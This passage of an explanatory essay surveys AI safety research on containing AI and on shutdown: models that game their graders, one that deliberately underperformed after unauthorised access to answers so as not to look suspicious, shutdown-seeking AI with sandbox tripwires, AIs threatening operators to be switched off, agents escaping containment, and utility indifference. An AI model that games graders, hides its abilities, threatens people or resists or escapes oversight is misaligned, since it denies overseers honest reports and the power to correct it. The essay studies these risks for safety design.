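3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. Breaking the promise would let it finish.

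An earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which suggests that training made the model give more weight to its grader's preferences. In a separate test of coding style, another model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after it learned to cheat for reward. A third model's rose only from 2 to 15.

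This is fairly strong evidence that some trained models do seek reward, at least in programming tasks. However, it comes mostly from short tasks, and the o3 results cover a single training run. The researchers' definition also includes models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Such a model wouldn't stop at the maximum reward, because it doesn't seek reward for its own sake.

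A model that can get a perfect score may not take it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behaviour is closer to protecting an advantage than to taking the maximum score and stopping.

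Outside training and tests, there may be no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model's target is then undefined, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. An escaped language model might find no reward mechanism to seize unless its developers had left one running.

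## An AI whose goal is to be shut down

An AI whose goal is to be shut down stops running once it succeeds, so unlike an AI that has seized control of its own reward, it has no reason to keep running to protect what it gained. If it found a way out of its box, it would use it to shut itself down. Its designers still have to get useful work from an AI that would rather be off, and make sure that it doesn't hurt anyone in order to switch itself off.

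### When death is worth zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied when an agent avoids its own death and when it seeks it. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. They mainly analyze AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a generally intelligent agent that no computer could run. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if it would receive zero reward forever after death.

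Whether zero is attractive depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent with ten steps left can work, idle or shut itself down:

| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | The same rewards minus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × −0.4 = −4 |
| Idle | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × −0.8 = −8 |
| Shut down now | 0 | 0 |

If 1 is subtracted from every reward, working still earns more than idling. In the standard theory, such a change doesn't affect an agent's behaviour. Here it moves shutdown from the worst choice to the best, because the reward for shutdown stays at zero. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid any action certain to shut it down if its rewards are never negative, and will take the first chance to be shut down if they are all negative.

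An agent that has to learn about its environment can't learn anything from its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that a safe world and a world with a 10% chance of death at each step are equally likely. After it survives ten steps, the probability it gives to the risky world falls to about 26%, even if it lives in that world. An agent that wanted to die would have similar trouble learning which off-switches work, because it would remember trying only the ones that failed.

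Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could act as a tripwire. An AI that became able to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden act or watch for it. They also warned that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a significant design problem.

### A goal behind a barrier

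In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed the idea into a way of getting work done. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, but a barrier prevents it from shutting itself down. The operators remove the barrier once the AI has done enough of what they ask. If the AI develops a dangerous ability first, it can use that ability to get past the barrier and shut down.

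The barrier between the AI and its shutdown button depends on which ability the operators fear. If they fear hacking, they could keep the button in a digital safe that only a capable hacker could open. If the AI isn't supposed to reach the internet, they could put the shutdown procedure on a website. A robot could work in a locked room with a clearly marked button on the other side of the door.

Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold, and could train the AI by giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They could also use the same goal for any job.

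They also expect less of what they call entrenchment, in which an AI keeps using resources to make sure it has reached its goal, as when Bostrom's AI recounts its 32 paperclips. An AI that has shut down can't recount anything. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain it exists. The AI would have to take any precautions before it first succeeded in shutting down.

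The third benefit is that an escape would act as a tripwire, because it would end with the AI off and its operators aware that their barrier was too weak. One worry is that this AI would try harder than others to become dangerous, since dangerous abilities could help it get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson doubt this, because hacking and similar abilities are useful for almost any goal. They add that this AI would use them only to shut itself down, which is true if the new abilities let it reach the shutdown button before anything else.

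### Threatening people to get switched off

People normally discourage an AI from misbehaving by being ready to shut it down. If the AI wants to be shut down, that readiness gives it a reason to misbehave. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues warned in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an AI with too strong a preference for shutdown might do harm on purpose so that its programmers would shut it down.

Suppose the AI loses 1 point for each step it runs. Doing its job takes 100 steps, so it ends with −100. If a threat gets it switched off after 5 steps, it ends with −5. The AI will therefore make the threat unless its operators can ensure that it loses fewer points by doing its job or more by making the threat.

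Goldstein and Robinson propose a slow shutdown, in which operators cut a misbehaving AI's computing power until it can barely run and can't manipulate anyone. If this lasted 200 steps, the AI would lose 205 points by making the threat, so doing the job would be better. They see manipulation as a sign that the operators designed the barriers badly. In their example, an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones until somebody turns it off. Its operators can then change its surroundings and start again, having lost very little. They say a critic could defeat the proposal only by showing that good barriers are impossible to design.

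This is too much to require of the critic. Good barriers may be possible, but designers have to find them before an AI does something much worse than draw unpleasant pictures. A slow shutdown works only if the operators can impose it before the AI carries out its threat. It is also a threat of the kind Carlsmith opposes, because it deters the AI by keeping it in a condition it wants to leave.

Goldstein and Robinson note that operators who catch the AI trying to overpower them could instead give in and let it shut down at once. Unlike paying a blackmailer, this ends the danger, because a switched-off AI can't come back with another demand. But if the AI knows that they will always give in, it has little reason to do any work. Goldstein and Robinson call such a loss of usefulness a safety tax and worry that some firms would refuse to accept it. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only while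 testing a development process, then building systems with other goals for customers, though those systems would have no tripwire.

### An off-switch between two sandboxes

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the AI something else to do when it can't shut down. The forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* describes the same order of goals, and takes its name from a cartoon character who wants above all to stop existing and does people's errands only as a second aim. Conitzer's arrangement has five parts:

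1. The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly, with little effect on the world. If it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful.
2. It runs in an inner sandbox that is deliberately rather weak. People should start to worry about any AI that can leave it, but the sandbox should be no stronger than that.
3. Just outside the inner sandbox is an off-switch that is simple, fast and reliable.
4. An outer sandbox, as strong as the designers can make it, surrounds both.
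5. A restricted channel, such as text messages, lets the AI do its job.

The designers tell the AI about the switch. They also give the inner sandbox several exits, one for each ability they fear. One exit could be a public website that triggers shutdown as soon as the AI visits it, so an AI that gained free use of the web could reach its goal by going there. For manipulation, Conitzer suggests an exit that requires solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real operator, so that the AI solves them first.

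Suppose different AIs all value shutdown at 1,000 and an hour of useful work at 10. Spending an hour on the exits is then worthwhile if it gives more than a 1% chance of shutdown.

| AI | Chance of leaving the inner sandbox in an hour | Chance of leaving the outer sandbox | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.1% | 0 | Works |
| Moderately capable | 60% | 0.1% | Leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch |
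| Very capable | 100% | 90% | Presses the switch at once |

For the weak AI, an hour spent trying to reach the switch is worth 1, while an hour of work is worth 10. The moderately capable AI can expect 600 from trying to reach the switch. The very capable AI could probably escape the outer sandbox, but it would reach the switch first, which is worth 1,000, and nothing outside is worth more. It therefore has no reason to try to break through the outer sandbox, which is the barrier its operators most need to hold.

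Conitzer calls this a tripwire "that the AI wants to succeed". An ordinary tripwire has to catch an AI that may be hiding its abilities, and the people who design the tripwire may not know what to look for. In Conitzer's scheme, the AI has a reason to reveal a new ability by using it. The scheme combines capability control with motivation selection, because the sandboxes work only if the AI wants to be shut down.

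One drawback is that the AI may waste time looking for exits. If shutdown took absolute priority, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would outweigh any amount of work. Conitzer thinks designers can get the AI to give up soon and start working. In the example, it does so when failed attempts lower its estimated chance of success below 1% an hour. Raising the value of shutdown to 100,000 would lower that threshold to 0.01%, making the AI more likely to use an exit but less likely to get any work done.

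### Stopping without doing damage

An AI whose only goal is to be shut down might achieve it in a terrible way, such as blowing up the world, to use Conitzer's example. His main remedy is to make the off switch easier to use than any other method. The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal is to press the switch, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then press it repeatedly to be sure. If the goal is to shut down, the AI might do so by some other route. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the switch. He would also draw on unfinished research into training AIs to affect their surroundings as little as possible.

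The AI might also delay shutdown to make success more certain. Suppose the switch works 99% of the time and the AI gets only one try. It could raise this to 99.9% by first disabling anyone who could interfere, but with a 5% risk that people catch it and take the switch away. Its overall chance would then be 0.95 × 0.999, or about 95%, so it should press the switch immediately. Goldstein and Robinson rely on this kind of trade-off when they say that a reasonable attempt at shutdown is safer for the AI than trying to overpower people first. Preparing would be the better plan if the switch worked only 90% of the time, or if the risk of being caught were only 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on a very reliable switch and on an AI that reaches it before becoming powerful enough to prepare without risk.

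To prepare for its shutdown, an AI might build helpers that check the shutdown and finish the job if it fails. These helpers might keep running after the original AI has gone. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI designing a helper faces the same problem as people designing an AI: the helper may misunderstand its instructions. The AI therefore has a reason to make the helper seek shutdown too. But the AI needs the helper to behave only until the AI's own shutdown is complete. A disaster the helper causes a week later doesn't count against the AI's goal.

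Conitzer also considers an AI that keeps running to help other AIs shut down. It might reason that AIs like itself will probably make the same choice, so its helping them is evidence that they will help it. Adding "without outside help from other AIs" to the goal might prevent this. He admits that such reasoning seems fanciful for present systems, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a more capable AI would be.

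### Abilities that open no exit

An AI could develop a dangerous ability to manipulate people through its text channel and still be unable to leave the inner sandbox. It could then shut down only through its operators. Conitzer says the inner sandbox would in that case be too strong, and its designers should have added an exit for that ability. They can do so only if they anticipate the ability. Lampson had the same problem when listing channels.

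He sets out what it would take to guarantee that developers never build a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI that lies between the two before they build anything stronger.
- That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

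If all of this is true, a dangerous AI never appears, because an earlier one would have shut down and the developers would have stopped. The proof is only a few lines long, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how much has to be assumed for it to work.

Suppose we score hacking and persuasion from 0 to 10, and an AI is dangerous if it reaches 8 in either. The inner sandbox has one exit, which requires a hacking score of 5. An AI that scores 3 in hacking and 9 in persuasion is dangerous but can't get out. Adding an exit that requires a persuasion score of 5 fixes this, as long as developers test a model that scores 6 or 7 in persuasion before they build one that scores 9. If the persuasion score jumps from 4 to 9 between one model and the next, the new model may still use the exit, but developers get no warning from a safer model first.

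An incomplete set of exits could still help, because the AI may gain an ability that opens one before it gains an ability that doesn't. Conitzer also notes that developers can add the shutdown goal to other safety methods. He can't prove that adding it never makes things worse, because an AI without that goal might escape and happen to do a great deal of good. A more likely problem is that the AI does damage while searching for an exit. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for something that turned out to be useless to them, and an AI with the shutdown goal could likewise do damage by looking for its off-switch in the wrong place.

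### Switching it back on

An AI that shuts itself down soon after it starts is safe but useless to the laboratory that built it. The quickest remedy is to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart. If the hacking exit starts at 5 and the laboratory raises it by 1 after each shutdown, three restarts bring it to 8, a level at which the AI is already dangerous. Conitzer thinks developers should restart only if they have studied the shutdown and learned something that justifies continuing. He fears that they will compete over who can tolerate the most risk. This concern is plausible, because OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood how agents had got out in May.

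Restarts also affect what the AI has reason to do. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. This is more likely if it also has a secondary goal to pursue after restarting, as Conitzer's AI does. They expect an AI that wants to stay off permanently to take fewer precautions. But such an AI could have a reason to disable people who might restart it. Designers might avoid both problems with a goal that concerns only the end of the current run.

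The opposite danger is that the AI stays on for years, then finds an exit and shuts down after a hospital, for example, has come to depend on it completely. The hospital could go back to an older version, unless the AI got out by using a published discovery that older versions could use too. Conitzer's partial remedy is to build exits that an AI either gets through immediately or never gets through. That would be difficult, because most puzzles can be solved given enough time.

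### Learning some other goal

All of this assumes that the AI really wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI trained to press a button might come to care about pressing the button, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button from the power and keep pressing. It might instead learn to maximise how many times it shuts down. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all, doing great harm to everyone else.

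Training can also go wrong if it rewards progress towards shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead an agent to stay there forever. Suppose trainers give an AI 20 points for shutting down, and also 1 point for each step it spends within reach of the switch, to teach it to get there. If the AI expects to run for more than 20 further steps, it gets more points by staying near the switch than by pressing it. The trainers would have produced an AI that escapes from the inner sandbox but doesn't shut itself down.

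Instructions can also conflict with the goal. Conitzer imagines a language model that has learned to complete every objective it receives. If it were told to shut down if possible and otherwise to do a job, it might delay shutting down until it had done the job as thoroughly as it could, perhaps changing a great deal in the world. It is also unclear what shutdown means for a language model. In OpenAI's July tests, ending one agent's run would have left the others active. Most agents can already end their own run, so designers would have to define a kind of shutdown that is harder to reach.

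If training fails to make an AI want to be shut down, the tripwire gives no warning. An AI that secretly wants something else has no reason to press the switch, so operators can't tell it from one that wants to be shut down but is too weak to reach the switch. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal doesn't help against an AI that imitates a safe one until its release. Operators could occasionally put the switch within easy reach and see whether the AI presses it, but an AI that recognised the test could press it to appear safe. Goldstein and Robinson, Martin and colleagues, and Conitzer have proposed this goal without reporting experiments on trained models, so whether training can produce it reliably is an open question.

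### An AI that doesn't care about the button

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed the main alternative, an AI that is indifferent to being shut down. Armstrong imagined an AI rigged with explosives and a person ready to set them off if it turned against humanity. An ordinary AI would disable the explosives or stop the person before turning. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on would leave both alone, because interfering would only complicate its plans. Armstrong proposed making the two values equal by adjusting the AI's utility, which doesn't require understanding what else the AI wants.

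Soares and colleagues examined shutdown as part of the wider problem of making an AI corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. In their view, a good solution should make the AI shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press. The AI should also build only helpers that shut down when the button is pressed, and otherwise do its normal job.

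The AI has to place the right value on shutdown. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort of doing either reduces the value of continuing to 9.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent a press | Try to cause a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
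| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

Only in the middle row does the AI leave the button alone. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more generally that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press, even at a cost. A fixed value also goes out of date. If the AI wins a lottery that makes continuing worth 50, a shutdown value of 10 is suddenly far too low. The indifference method therefore adds a correction to the value of shutdown:

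f = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown if somebody does).

If continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 4, the correction is 6. After the lottery win it becomes 46.

The correction keeps the AI from giving up anything to influence the button, but Soares and colleagues found that it fails in other ways. For example, an AI that writes software for building machinery won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button. If leaving out that feature makes shutdown worse, the correction adds enough utility to offset the loss.

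The AI also plans as if nobody will press the button, which can give it an incentive to press the button itself, the kind of incentive indifference was supposed to remove. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the AI builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The AI considers only that case, so it values the plan at 10. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

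Goldstein and Robinson accept that indifference deals better with the manipulation problem critics raised against their proposal, but think it would be much harder to train because it needs a precise balance between two goals. The AI they propose isn't corrigible, since it might resist being given a different goal that would make it less likely to shut down.

The need for either method depends on how often AIs would resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that such resistance is less certain than the usual argument implies, because an agent may have many final goals, and staying on might help some and hinder others. That is a reason to test particular systems, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent would accept shutdown if it had a single task that it could finish only by staying on.

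For containment, the important difference is what each AI gains by escaping. An indifferent AI may still value freedom, because indifference changes only its attitude to the shutdown button. If it escapes, people can stop it only if they notice and the button works wherever the AI has gone. An AI that wants to be shut down has no use for anything beyond the off switch, provided that training gave it that goal and its designers put the switch where it will look first.
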